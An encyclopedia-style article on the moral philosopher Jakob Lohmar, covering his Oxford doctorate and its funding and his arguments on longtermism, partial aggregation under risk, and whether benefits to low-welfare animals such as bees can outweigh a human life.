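# Jakob Lohmar: career and work in moral philosophy

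## Education, Oxford doctorate and institutional ties

Jakob Lohmar is a moral philosopher who studied in Germany and then moved to the University of Oxford for a doctorate on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are of particular moral importance. He also works on the ethics of helping animals whose capacity for welfare is far smaller than ours. In March 2024 he won the graduate category of the National Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2024), and a year later the *Journal of Practical Ethics* published his article *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025). There is little public information about his career, and most of it comes from a short biography he wrote and from the accounts of his funders.

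### Studies in Germany

According to his biography on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lohmar studied philosophy and "a bit of economics" in Germany. For a couple of years he helped organise EA Bonn, a local group of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. He also worked as a research assistant for a few semesters and taught seminars on moral uncertainty and the epistemology of disagreement.

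Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or which moral reasons are correct. Someone who half believes a theory that forbids an act and half believes another that requires it still has to do something, and philosophers disagree about how such a person should choose. The epistemology of disagreement concerns how far we should revise a belief when we learn that someone with the same evidence and equally good judgement has reached the opposite view. The two subjects overlap in ethics, where disagreement among careful people is a reason for doubt. Moral uncertainty later became part of Lohmar's dissertation, so these seminars are the earliest known sign of the interests he took to Oxford.

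Lohmar does not state the university, his degrees or the years. The Bonn group suggests the University of Bonn, but people can run a local group without a degree from the local university, and the seminars may have taken place elsewhere. It is also unclear whether he taught as a student or after finishing. In an early comment on the forum, written when he was already a doctoral student at Oxford, he said he had been involved in effective altruism for several years but had so far only read the site's posts.

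### The doctorate and its funding

The earliest dated record of Lohmar's Oxford doctorate, or DPhil, is a grant of $88,557 from the EA Infrastructure Fund. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists the payout date as 2 April 2021. The fund is part of EA Funds, which pools donations and has small committees choose the recipients. Lohmar's grant was the fourth-largest of 26 in that round and made up about 7 per cent of the money. The fund did not publish how many years the grant would cover.

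Michelle Hutchinson, the committee member who wrote up the decision, described Lohmar as "studying under Hilary Greaves", an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. No other statement about his supervision is known, so it is unclear whether Greaves supervised the project throughout or whether there was a second supervisor.

When the thesis was still a plan, Hutchinson expected the grant's main benefit to come from Lohmar gaining skill in the field, and less from the research itself. She argued that academic philosophy does not highly value relevance to action, which makes it hard for researchers to keep to useful questions, but she took Lohmar's background as strong evidence that he would. Another committee member, Max Daniel, retroactively withdrew from the decision because of an updated conflict-of-interest plan for his position at Oxford.

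The grant also came up as an example in a small dispute about the fund's scope. EA Funds has a separate Long-Term Future Fund, and in the comments on *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), the forum version of the report, one donor liked the longtermist projects but had not expected this fund to pay for them. Hutchinson replied that the Lohmar grant fitted "fairly clearly" within its scope. The director of the Happier Lives Institute, which had itself received money from the fund, worried that a committee of enthusiastic longtermists might turn it into a second long-term fund against its donors' wishes, but said there was no sign of this in the current round. Under a rule it had published, the EA Infrastructure Fund could support longtermist work if the applicant had chosen to apply there, if the work built infrastructure in some sense, or if it spanned several causes.

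No source says when Lohmar began his doctorate, but the grant gives a rough idea. It was paid in April 2021, and Oxford's academic year starts in October, so he could equally have been about to begin that autumn or already enrolled. Hutchinson wrote of questions that Lohmar "currently plans" to examine, which suggests an early stage in either case.

By July 2022 the thesis was titled *Longtermism about the Moral Goodness of Acts*. On a Heinrich Böll Foundation page from that month, Lohmar says he makes a case for longtermism and then asks whether moral reasons other than good outcomes could still favour the problems of the present. This German political foundation, which is close to the Green party, awards scholarships to students and doctoral candidates. In the acknowledgements of the 2025 article, Lohmar thanks it for a scholarship and EA Funds for a grant, so his support came from both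 inside and outside the effective altruism movement. The size and years of the scholarship are not public.

Lohmar's Oxford college is St Anne's. The college called him a DPhil candidate and misspelt his surname in its news item on the 2024 prize, *Two St Anne's students Jakob Lomar and Ayesha Chakravarti win*. Doctoral students at Oxford belong to a college as well as a faculty, so his membership of St Anne's does not imply a job there. The 2025 article lists his affiliation as "University of Oxford" and gives a St Anne's address for correspondence and his ORCID researcher identifier, 0000-0003-1182-5780. Lohmar consulted one of the web pages in its reference list on 29 July 2025, so the address was probably current that summer.

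Lohmar's current status is less clear. The forum profile calls him a "DPhil Student in Philosophy", but it is undated and may be out of date. A Bluesky profile still read "PhD student" in December 2025. No thesis by Lohmar has been found in the Oxford University Research Archive, the university's online repository, nor has any post held in 2026. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four years, so a student who began in 2021 would have been near the end by late 2025 or already over the usual time, which is common. The missing thesis is only weak evidence about whether he has finished, because a finished thesis can take months to appear in the archive and some authors delay its release. There is no record of him teaching at Oxford, and the German seminars are his only known teaching.

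### Ties to the Global Priorities Institute

In the forum biography, Lohmar wrote that he planned to keep contributing to global priorities research after the DPhil. This is academic research into which problems someone who wants to do the most good should tackle first. For most of his doctorate, Oxford had an institute for this research, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), where philosophers, economists and psychologists worked. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

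Lohmar's closest link to GPI was Greaves, whom the institute marks as staff in its list of publications. His other links are acknowledgements for comments on drafts. In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson, who was also on GPI's staff, thanks Lohmar along with Greaves, Tomi Francis and two others. The paper is close to the subject of the thesis Lohmar was writing, on moral reasons against longtermism. It concerns people who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson argues against them with a series of impossibility results, which prove that certain attractive principles cannot all be true together, and concludes that rejecting longtermism this robustly has severe theoretical drawbacks.

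In the 2025 article, Lohmar in turn thanks Francis, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, among others. Mogensen had been a Senior Research Fellow and Assistant Director at GPI since 2019, according to the University of Oxford's *Andreas Mogensen* page. GPI's list marks Thomas as staff but does not mark Francis as staff, so it is not clear where Francis worked at the time. Lohmar also thanks Ben Davies, Leonard Dung, Jeff Sebo and a colloquium audience, so his readers were not all from one institute.

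One of GPI's philosophers supervised Lohmar, at least in 2021, and he exchanged comments on drafts with others there. Neither fact shows that he held a post at GPI, since students don't join a supervisor's institute automatically and philosophers thank anyone who has read a draft. GPI does not identify him as staff, and no source describes him as a fellow or visitor there. No co-authored papers by Lohmar have been found.

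### Longtermism, existential risk and aggregation

Longtermism is based on the idea that a huge number of people could live in the far future, and that we may be able to affect whether they live and how well. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In the summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Lohmar gives nuclear war and extreme climate change as examples. Such a catastrophe would make good lives impossible for all potential future generations, so reducing the risk could have a higher expected value than anything aimed at the present. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a trillion people will live provided that humanity survives, a measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, although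 it will most likely make no difference.

Non-consequentialism is the family of moral views that hold that good outcomes are not all that matters in deciding how to act. Consequentialists rank actions by their expected outcomes. Non-consequentialists may also hold, for instance, that we have special obligations to people we have personal relationships with, so a parent may have to save their own child even if saving a stranger would do slightly more good.

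One long-running dispute between such views concerns aggregation, which means adding up benefits to different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Philosophers often test it on a case called life for headaches, which Alastair Norcross introduced in 1997. We can either save one person from losing a long and good life or relieve a number of other people of a mild headache. If every benefit counts towards the total, and saving the life has value *L* while relieving one headache has value *h*, we ought to let the person die when there are more than *L*/*h* headaches.

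Many people find this unacceptable and would save the life no matter how many headaches there were. Norcross thinks we should give up that intuition. Lohmar cites Dale Dorsey as one of the many philosophers who think it is correct.

Those who keep the intuition could refuse to add up benefits at all, as John Taurek did in 1977. But if we ought to save one life rather than prevent one case of permanent paralysis, and numbers never matter, then we ought also to save that one life rather than prevent a billion cases. Lohmar, citing Derek Parfit's reply to Taurek, finds this highly implausible, since the number of cases of paralysis does seem to matter.

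Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements. On this view, we may add up smaller benefits against a larger one only if they are relevant to it, meaning that enough of them could outweigh it. Preventing paralysis is relevant to saving a life, but relieving a mild headache is not, a contrast T. M. Scanlon drew in 1998. By itself the definition only labels the two verdicts, so a partial aggregationist must also explain what makes a benefit relevant. The natural answer is its size compared with the larger benefit. Paralysis is bad enough to be weighed against death, while a headache is far too minor. Lohmar states this answer as the condition that the smaller benefit be "sufficiently large" compared to the other, without fixing a minimum ratio.

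## The doctoral project: longtermism without consequentialism

### The thesis described in 2022

In his 2022 summary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Lohmar chooses one version of longtermism for his dissertation, roughly the view that the morally best actions we can take now are those with the best effects on the far future.

This is a claim about the moral goodness of acts, and it is easy to confuse with claims about outcomes or duties. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen distinguishes axiological longtermism, the view that the option with the best prospects for the far future is often the best option overall, from deontic longtermism, the view that we often ought to choose that option. Lohmar's thesis lies between the two. Giving a kidney to a stranger may be morally better than keeping it without being a duty, and the act with the best consequences may not be the morally best one if it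 breaks a serious promise. In a later forum comment, Lohmar complained that moral philosophers read "deontic" so narrowly that they leave out normative questions he finds more interesting.

The case for the thesis is the expected-value argument for reducing existential risk, which depends on how many people could live in the far future. Curran (2025) reports in *Longtermism and aggregation* that Greaves and her co-author William MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion or more on a very conservative calculation.

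Lohmar then challenges the thesis by suggesting that we may have special obligations to people alive now and to the next generation, based on our personal relations to them. It might then be morally best to work on extreme poverty even if we could do more good by targeting the far future. This argument is incomplete, because most people in rich countries have no personal relation to anyone in extreme poverty, at least not like a parent's to a child. The obligation would need a wider basis that covers living strangers but not strangers a thousand years from now. It would also have to be very strong. Even if parents may put their own child first when the alternative is slightly better, it does not follow that they may do so when it is thousands of times better.

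Lohmar also asks what is morally best given our moral uncertainty, which depends on how we deal with that uncertainty. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that special obligations take priority, and who acts on the most likely theory, will focus on the present. Someone who weights each theory by its probability and its stakes may focus on the far future even with a small credence in longtermism, because so much is at stake if longtermism is true. Lohmar does not favour either method in his summary.

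### The 2023 talk: aggregation under risk

By 2023 the project had turned to aggregation. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's page *DPhil Seminar (Friday - Week 7, TT23)* has the abstract of a talk from that summer term on whether longtermism is compatible with limits on aggregation. The abstract does not name the speaker, but Lohmar made the same claims on the Effective Altruism Forum that October and said he was writing a paper on the subject, so the talk is very probably his.

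The standard argument for longtermism relies on adding up benefits to a vast number of future people. Partial aggregation alone does not block this, since a future person could gain a whole life, which is clearly relevant to another life. The difficulty is that we can usually give each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, and a partial aggregationist has to decide whether a tiny chance of a large benefit counts as large or small.

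Suppose we can either save one identified person from certain death or remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of a million other people. Removing the risk saves ten lives in expectation, so anyone who aggregates without limits will protect the million.

On the ex ante view, we measure each person's claim to help by their prospects before the outcome is known. If death is an equal loss, *L*, for everyone, the identified person has a claim of size *L* and each of the million has a claim of *L*/100,000. For someone with fifty years left to live, the smaller claim is like losing a little over four hours of life. If we treat a loss of that size like a mild headache, it is irrelevant when weighed against a death, and we should save the one. Adding more people makes no difference, because irrelevant claims never add up. If a hundred billion people faced the same risk, a million of them would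 die in expectation, and we should still save the one. Philosophers call this the statistical-lives problem.

On the ex post view, we look instead at the harms people end up with. If a lottery will pick exactly ten of the million to die, we know that ten people will die, and we should treat them as if we knew their names, so their deaths outweigh one death. But existential risks are all-or-nothing. Suppose a single catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the whole million. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as in the lottery, but almost certainly nobody will die. Many ex post theorists would discount each possible death by its improbability, which again leaves a million tiny claims against one large one.

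The speaker accepts that neither view fits well with longtermism, but calls both highly implausible and argues that we should reject or amend them. The speaker also argues that the amended views are compatible with longtermism. The second part of the talk defends another way of limiting aggregation under risk, which the literature has largely overlooked. According to the abstract, this view is more plausible than the two standard views and also compatible with longtermism, so rejecting full aggregation does not make longtermism much less plausible.

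The abstract does not describe this third view, and no paper, draft or thesis by Lohmar setting it out has been found. In the October discussion he promised to say when his paper was ready to read and said he might write a forum post about it.

The closest available work is by Tomi Francis. In the same discussion, Lohmar mentioned that a then unpublished paper by Francis reached similar results. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) thanks Lohmar for comments and also rejects the standard ex ante and ex post views. The paper opens with a choice between saving a hundred Texans from certain death and removing a one in ten thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed. On both standard views, we should save the Texans. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people in expectation.

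Francis's main argument against the ex post view also uses a lottery. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of a hundred million tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. Someone will almost certainly die, so on the ex post view the fingers are irrelevant. But if only one man, Bill, holds a ticket, we may clearly prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the small risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk is the same in both cases. If his claim makes the fingers irrelevant only when other people hold tickets too, we are no longer comparing people one by one, which was the point of limiting aggregation.

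Francis concludes that a claim against a small risk of death is relevant to a claim against certain death, and calls this position "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance". On this view, a low probability makes a claim weigh less but does not stop it from counting. Awkwardly, the fingers now count in the large lottery too, and there are enough of them to outweigh a nearly certain death. Lohmar's view may be the same or quite different.

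### The exchange on contractualism

Lohmar's public case against the ex ante view comes from a discussion of *If contractualism, then AMF*, an October 2023 Rethink Priorities post by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator. Contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if and because we cannot justify it to others. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets. Fischer and his collaborator argue that contractualists should generally favor such charities over work on existential risk.

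They first argue that contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. They then assume that the ex ante version of contractualism is the most plausible, and extend the point to risks. In their example, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. Protecting the 200 would save two lives in expectation and protecting Amy only half a life, but a contractualist should probably protect Amy, because her claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's. Finally, they argue that bednets reduce some people's risk of death far more than work on existential risk reduces anyone's. But they allow that if extinction is likely enough within the lifetimes of people now alive, as some believe because of AI, and we can reduce that risk enough, even a contractualist should work on it.

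By 15 October 2023, Lohmar had replied in the forum thread on the Rethink Priorities post. He agreed that on the ex ante view we should not focus on existential risk, but doubted that the view supports bednets. A bednet charity has so many possible recipients that each has only a small chance of benefiting. It might be better to help needy people we know, even if they benefit a hundred times less. For instance, a guaranteed benefit worth a hundredth as much as being saved gives someone a stronger claim than a one in a thousand chance of being saved.

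His main objection was that the ex ante view is "clearly wrong" because of the statistical-lives problem. The view implies that we should save one identified person rather than definitely save a million people chosen at random from a large enough population. Lohmar added that it implies we should help the identified person even if they stood to lose only a finger.

Fischer replied, without trying to solve the problem, that every moral theory has horrible implications, so we should check whether different theories lead to roughly the same practical conclusions. The ex ante view favours the identified person only if all else is equal, which it often isn't, and the strength of a claim also depends on factors such as the cost of helping. Elsewhere in the thread, Fischer explained that the post was meant to defend the conditional in its title, not contractualism itself. Anyone who gives views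 of this kind some credence should probably not put all their resources into reducing existential risk.

Lohmar answered that the statistical-lives problem is as close to a "knock-down argument" as it gets, and that the ex ante view deserves no more than negligible weight. He thought that an ideal analysis under moral uncertainty would include the view, but that people tend to give it too much weight, which is worse than leaving it out for now. He and Fischer agreed that the implication is bad but disagreed about how much one bad implication should lower our confidence in a theory.

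Lohmar was confident partly because he knew of no one who accepts the implication. He said that defenders of the ex ante view usually retreat to the claim that it captures only one kind of moral reason among several. Johann Frick, for example, adds reasons to promote people's well-being, which can favour the larger group. Francis objects that if those extra reasons give the right answers without letting headaches outweigh deaths, they already serve as a theory of partial aggregation, so the ex ante part is unnecessary. But Lohmar's generalisation has at least one apparent exception, Bastian Steuwer, whom Francis reads as finding the ex ante verdict defensible, at least where the probabilities are objective and do not merely reflect our ignorance. By Lohmar's own standard, this is a reason to be somewhat less sure.

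### Curran's argument against longtermism

Fischer wrote the post partly to complement the work of Emma Curran, who argues that longtermism conflicts with limits on aggregation on both the ex ante and the ex post view. When Lohmar commented on Curran's work in 2023, it was available as a working paper, *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022). The published version (2025) sets out the argument using a case about a philanthropist called Arthur.

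Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund research on AI security. A hundred million people face a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that risk. The research would save 50 people in expectation, 40 more than the treatment, but it lowers each person's risk of death by only one in two million.

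On the ex ante view, what Arthur should do depends on whether claims that small are relevant to the patients' claims. Under Curran's test, which builds on work by Alex Voorhoeve, a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you may let someone else suffer the larger harm to avoid the smaller one yourself. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and crossing it carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Most of us think he must cross. Tiny risks of death therefore fail the test, and Arthur should treat the patients.

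On the ex post view, much depends on how the risk is spread. If each of the hundred million faced an independent risk, Arthur could expect about 50 fewer deaths and could justify his choice to the patients on that basis. But the catastrophe will kill either everyone or no one, and there is only a one in two million chance that his donation makes the difference. He would be letting ten people die and would almost certainly save no one. Curran thinks adding up such heavily discounted claims would be disrespectful to the ten, and avoiding that kind of disrespect is one reason people limit aggregation. Zameska (2025) supports a similar distinction in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, arguing that contractualists must give priority to standpoints they know belong to actual people.

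Curran does not apply the argument to measures with a high chance of helping future people, such as leaving money in trust, and grants that future people might have stronger claims if we expect them to be very badly off.

Curran also considers a possible solution, which is to decide first which harms are relevant, so that a possible death counts against a certain one, and only then discount for probability. Curran objects that this would make us far too cautious. A new flight path might save many travellers time while exposing the only inhabitant of an island to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. If inconvenience is irrelevant to death however unlikely the death is, we could never allow the route. Francis's position seems to avoid this problem, because it lets broken fingers count against Bill's tiny risk of death.

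In the forum thread, Lohmar agreed that the ex post view Curran discusses does not fit well with reducing existential risk, but called it "not much better than the ex ante view" without saying why. The statistical-lives problem does not count against the ex post view, because on that view ten deaths that a lottery is certain to cause do outweigh one. In Arthur's case, funding the research would almost certainly prevent no deaths, so choosing the patients is much easier to accept. Lohmar's best-known objection therefore does not answer the ex post half of Curran's argument, and the case against that half currently depends on Francis.

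Lohmar hinted at his own answer. He found it plausible that a small chance of a much better future life grounds a more significant claim than watching part of a football match or avoiding a mild headache. Expected size alone cannot explain this. For someone with fifty years to live, removing a one in two million risk of death is worth about 13 minutes of life in expectation, less than one half of a football match. Lohmar would have to give weight to what is at stake if the risk comes true, as Francis does.

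In a GPI working paper, Karri Heikkinen also finds strong longtermism incompatible with a range of non-aggregative and partially aggregative views, and advises longtermists to argue against those views rather than modify their own. Lohmar thinks longtermists need to do neither, because the best way of limiting aggregation already leaves room for longtermism. Curran takes no side, but suggests there may be no consistent moral theory that both limits aggregation and lets us attend to catastrophic risks.

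### High stakes and reasons for action

Greaves and MacAskill argue more directly from the value of the far future to what we ought to do. According to their stakes-sensitivity principle, we ought to choose a near-best option when the value at stake is very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Enormous value is at stake in the far future, so if the principle holds, even non-consequentialists should accept longtermism as a claim about what we ought to do.

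The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended the principle on the Effective Altruism Forum against Charlotte Unruh, who thinks that our duty to help others is limited and does not require us to make things go best. Chappell imagines someone who could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything. He argues that it would be indecent to refuse because one's personal cause is music. If a second button supported the arts instead, some people would find it permissible to choose that one, but this would not be permissible if the first button prevented a genocide. Chappell adds that good people want to act well and not merely to do their duty, so the far future can guide their choices even if they have no duty to optimise it.

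In a comment probably from 2025, judging by its place in his forum profile, Lohmar agreed with much of this but said that a good objection remains, which he credited to Mogensen. Benefits may aggregate fully in determining how good an outcome is, but not in determining how much reason we have to act. We could then have only a fairly weak reason to perform an act with superb consequences, and constraints might outweigh that reason.

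Mogensen argues for this with Scanlon's case of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. We can rescue him only by interrupting the broadcast. Many people think we ought to save him no matter how many people are watching. Yet with enough viewers, letting the match continue seems to be the better outcome. Sparing a larger group slightly milder pain is better than sparing Jones, sparing an even larger group still milder pain is better again, and so on until we reach a huge number of annoyed football fans. Because "better than" is transitive, sparing the fans their annoyance must be better than sparing Jones. Mogensen thinks "ought to choose" is not transitive, so the same steps do not show that we ought to abandon Jones.

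Leaving Jones to suffer would break no special constraint, and rescuing him need not cost us much, so the case also counts against the principle with its conditions included. Chappell replied to Lohmar that full aggregation also seems true of what we should prefer, and that our reasons for action should follow our reasons for preference, since otherwise we might have to do something while hoping to fail. Lohmar thought one could hold such a view without conceptual confusion, but agreed that the combination is strange and said he needed to think more about it.

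Mogensen does not think that aggregation decides the issue, partly because he finds absolute priority for an identified life over any number of statistical lives "extremely implausible". Lohmar agrees. Mogensen sees a greater obstacle in the non-identity problem: what we do now changes which people will exist later, so a better future may not be better for anyone in particular. Choosing that future could then be better without being obligatory. This threatens Lohmar's thesis less than it would a claim about duty, because his thesis concerns the morally best acts.

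If Lohmar's 2023 argument succeeds, he can accept the objection to stakes-sensitivity and still be a longtermist. He would have to argue for longtermism by comparing people's claims under risk rather than from the size of the stakes alone.

### Creating happy people

The case for reducing existential risk is much stronger if creating happy people is good in itself. Many people doubt that it is, and think we have more reason to make existing people happy than to create new happy people. In an undated forum comment that appears to predate the exchange with Chappell, Lohmar called this view commonsensical but said that our intuitions are fragile and depend on the framing.

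Lohmar asks us to imagine that we could either double a happy person's happiness or create another person who is just as happy as the first one is now. Suppose we create the new person, who has a happy life and is grateful for it. He finds it intuitive that this was the right decision, and that making the first person happier would not have been better.

Total happiness is the same either way. Lohmar says he can even find it intuitive that we have *more* reason to create the happy person, but his example mainly supports the weaker claim that doing so is at least as good. In the example, we also look back from a world where that person exists and is grateful. If we had made the other choice, nobody would be there to regret it, and those who give priority to existing people think this matters.

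## Can benefits to small animals outweigh a human life?

In his published work, Lohmar applies partial aggregation to the choice between helping people and helping small animals such as bees, shrimp and salmon. He argues that enough benefits to small animals could in principle outweigh saving a person, even if no number of mild headaches can outweigh a human life and the most we could ever do for a bee is worth no more than relieving a headache.

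He first made this case in his Uehiro Prize essay. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the four finalists presented their papers and answered questions at the final on 12 March 2024. The judges were Roger Crisp, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Cristina Voinea. The 2025 article is longer, deals with more objections and ends with a different principle.

### Welfare ranges

A species' welfare range is the gap between the best and the worst lifetime well-being that its members can realistically have. This excludes cases such as a machine keeping mice alive in extreme pleasure for hundreds of years. A low-welfare species has a range several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. Lohmar explains in a footnote that a species with half the human range would not qualify, while one with less than 0.1 per cent of it would. He thinks we can sometimes say that one range is at least a certain number of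 times as large as another, though he does not think we can measure ranges exactly.

Lohmar thinks that invertebrates probably fall into this group, if they have any welfare at all, and that many small mammals, fish, reptiles and birds may too. These animals live shorter lives, their brains may allow only weaker pleasures and pains, and they cannot have goods such as scientific understanding. *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes a rough test by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who would not give up one day of human life for an extra lifetime as a fly. Since a human life lasts more than 28,000 days, Kagan infers that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in ours. But personal tastes can distort such tests, since someone might give up a year just to find out what flying is like.

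Length of life matters a great deal because Lohmar measures welfare over a lifetime. If welfare adds up evenly over time, an animal that lives for less than four weeks falls below 0.1 per cent even if it feels everything as intensely as we do. The claim that small animals have weaker feelings is less secure. According to the forum post *The acuity problem*, we should expect simpler animals to distinguish fewer levels of pain, but this does not directly show that their pains are milder.

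### The argument from tiny benefits

Lohmar begins with the best argument he can find against his own view:

1. A species' welfare range limits how much we can benefit any of its members. At most, we could raise one of them from the bottom of the range to the top.
2. The range of a low-welfare species is tiny compared with the human range.
3. So even the largest benefits to its members are tiny compared with the largest human benefits, such as saving someone who would go on to have a long and good life.
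4. If each of many benefits is tiny compared with a benefit to someone else, no number of them can outweigh it.
5. So no number of benefits to members of low-welfare species can outweigh saving a human life.

The argument depends on its fourth premise, which Lohmar calls Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits. The "life for headaches" case supports this premise. The premise also follows from a broader view, which Lohmar calls Compare Absolute Magnitudes, that a benefit's relevance depends on its comparative size.

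A common refinement gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Lohmar cites Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), the standard statement of partial aggregation. He argues against using this extra weight to make bees' claims relevant because of their low welfare. The extra weight should not make tiny benefits relevant, he says, since headaches could then outweigh a life whenever the people with headaches were badly off enough.

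The view that humans have absolute priority over animals is common but far from universal. When Rethink Priorities surveyed 490 people, many rated a human life as infinitely more valuable than an animal's, and many others gave every animal the same value as a human. Lohmar warns that self-interest may distort our judgement here, and that we cannot imagine how many small animals there are. Critics of partial aggregation similarly argue that we deny that headaches could outweigh a life only because we cannot picture enough headaches. Lohmar needs an answer to this argument if he wants to keep the view that no number of headaches outweighs a life. Mann (2026) defends the intuition against this charge in *The Relevance View*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University.

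### A species with a larger range than ours

Lohmar objects to the fourth premise with a thought experiment. He imagines a high-welfare species whose range is so large that ours is tiny in comparison, perhaps because its members live far longer or feel far more intensely. If the premise is true, we should save one of them rather than any number of humans. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong.

The example resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gets more well-being out of every resource than all of us together. Some people may think that such a creature should get everything, so Lohmar changes the numbers. Suppose the benefit to the creature is a million times the largest possible human benefit, but the same resources could give that largest benefit to a billion humans. Helping the humans would then do a thousand times as much good in total. The premise still implies that we should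 help the creature, because each human's benefit is tiny compared with the creature's.

Lohmar needs to claim only that the creature does not have absolute priority over people. The creature could still take precedence over a million of them. He adds that we have little selfish interest in this judgement, because we know of no such species. In a footnote, he credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with the idea that sentient artificial intelligences could become one, but he says that few people believe this, so it probably does not affect our intuitions. This answer would become weaker if more people came to expect such systems, because those people would have a selfish reason to deny the systems priority.

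A defender of human priority could reply that some human benefits are large in absolute terms, while all benefits to bees are small. On this view, every benefit above a certain threshold is relevant, and the threshold lies somewhere between the benefits to bees and these large human benefits. Lohmar finds the reply "suspiciously convenient and anthropocentric". Members of the high-welfare species would presumably put the threshold above anything that could happen to us, and we have no good reason to think that we have put it in the right place.

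Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a threshold separating claims to what human beings need for basic activities, such as close relationships, knowledge and play, from lesser claims. The threshold does not depend on amounts of welfare. Death and the loss of a limb lie above it and liver spots below it, and no number of claims below it can outweigh one above it. They developed this view for conflicts between humans. If we extend it to animals but still consider only human needs, Lohmar's complaint applies. If we consider what each creature needs for its own kind of life, a bee's life also lies above the threshold, and enough bees can outweigh a person.

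Another reply is that some human goods are lexically superior to anything a bee can have: no finite amount of the bee's goods could equal them in value. Our goods would then be infinitely greater than a bee's, while those of the high-welfare species are only finitely greater than ours, so the two cases would differ. Lohmar answers that such views have very implausible implications for human well-being. He also asks whether we would accept absolute priority for the high-welfare species if it had goods lexically superior to ours.

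### Fairness and empathy

Even if the fourth premise fails, another principle might still protect human priority, so Lohmar gives two arguments directly against it.

Lohmar argues that fairness requires us to help a species at least sometimes if we can do so effectively enough. If we could significantly benefit so many of its members that the total benefit exceeded some threshold, however high, it would be unfair to them never to do so. Human priority would in practice mean never helping them, because we can nearly always save human lives by donating to effective charities instead. Arguably, it would even rule out spending a minute helping a bee out of a room, because such minutes add up to time in which we could help a person. Lohmar compares this with disability. He says it may or may not be unfair to save a healthy person rather than one disabled person whose life contains less welfare,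 but it is obviously unfair to put one healthy life before any number of disabled lives.

The comparison does not settle the matter, because people who compare absolute sizes can also condemn the priority for healthy lives. A life with a disability is not tiny next to a life without one. They could add that their rule is impartial, because it treats a headache and a bee's life the same way if the two are the same size. Lohmar's best answer is that people with headaches have larger interests that do count, whereas bees have none and would always lose. But his opponents can deny the assumption behind this answer, that fairness depends on what a creature can have over its whole life and not on how much it stands to lose now.

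The argument from empathy considers the animal's perspective. The greatest joy a creature can feel would be a highlight of its life, even if we would hardly notice a joy that small, and its life is all it has. Lohmar allows that a bee may be unable to think about this, but asks which attitude would be appropriate for a creature with that kind of welfare. He concludes that it would be arrogant to treat its greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

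This probably does not show that what matters to the bee also matters when its interests conflict with someone else's. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) proposes that in such conflicts we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it before the strongest competing claim. Most of us could sympathise with someone who would rather keep their legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

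A bee passes the test as easily as a dying human if our sympathy depends on how large the loss is relative to everything the creature has, but it does no better than the person with the headache if our sympathy depends on the absolute size of the loss. The argument from empathy works only in the first case, so it seems to presuppose a relative measure more than it supports one. In the prize essay, Lohmar says that contractualists might reach results like his if they gave animals claims, which they usually do not.

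### Absolute and relative size

Both arguments suggest that we should measure a benefit relative to how much welfare its recipient can have. In the prize essay, Lohmar tentatively favoured a principle that uses only this relative measure, Compare Relative Magnitudes. We divide each benefit by the recipient's welfare range, or by something that correlates with it, and ask whether the results are close enough for one benefit to be relevant to the other. Saving a bee's life and saving a human life both take up a large part of the recipient's range, so on this principle bees' lives are relevant to ours.

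By 2025 Lohmar had found a serious problem with the view that only relative size matters. It implies that we should save one bee rather than spare the whole human population a headache, because a bee's life is a large part of a bee's range, while a headache is a tiny part of a human's. In the article, he therefore combines the two measures: a benefit is relevant to another if and only if its absolute size or its relative size is large enough in comparison.

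The following invented numbers illustrate how the principle works. A benefit is large enough if it is at least a tenth of the competing one. The welfare range is 1 for a bee, 100,000 for a human and 10 billion for a member of the high-welfare species. Saving a life is worth half the individual's welfare range, so 0.5, 50,000 and 5 billion respectively. Relieving a human headache is also worth 0.5.

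| Conflict | Ratio of absolute sizes | Ratio of relative sizes | Can enough of them outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches against a human life | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100,000 | No |
| Headaches against a bee's life | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100,000 | Yes |
| Human lives against a high-welfare life | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 1 | Yes |
| Bees' lives against a human life | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 1 | Yes |

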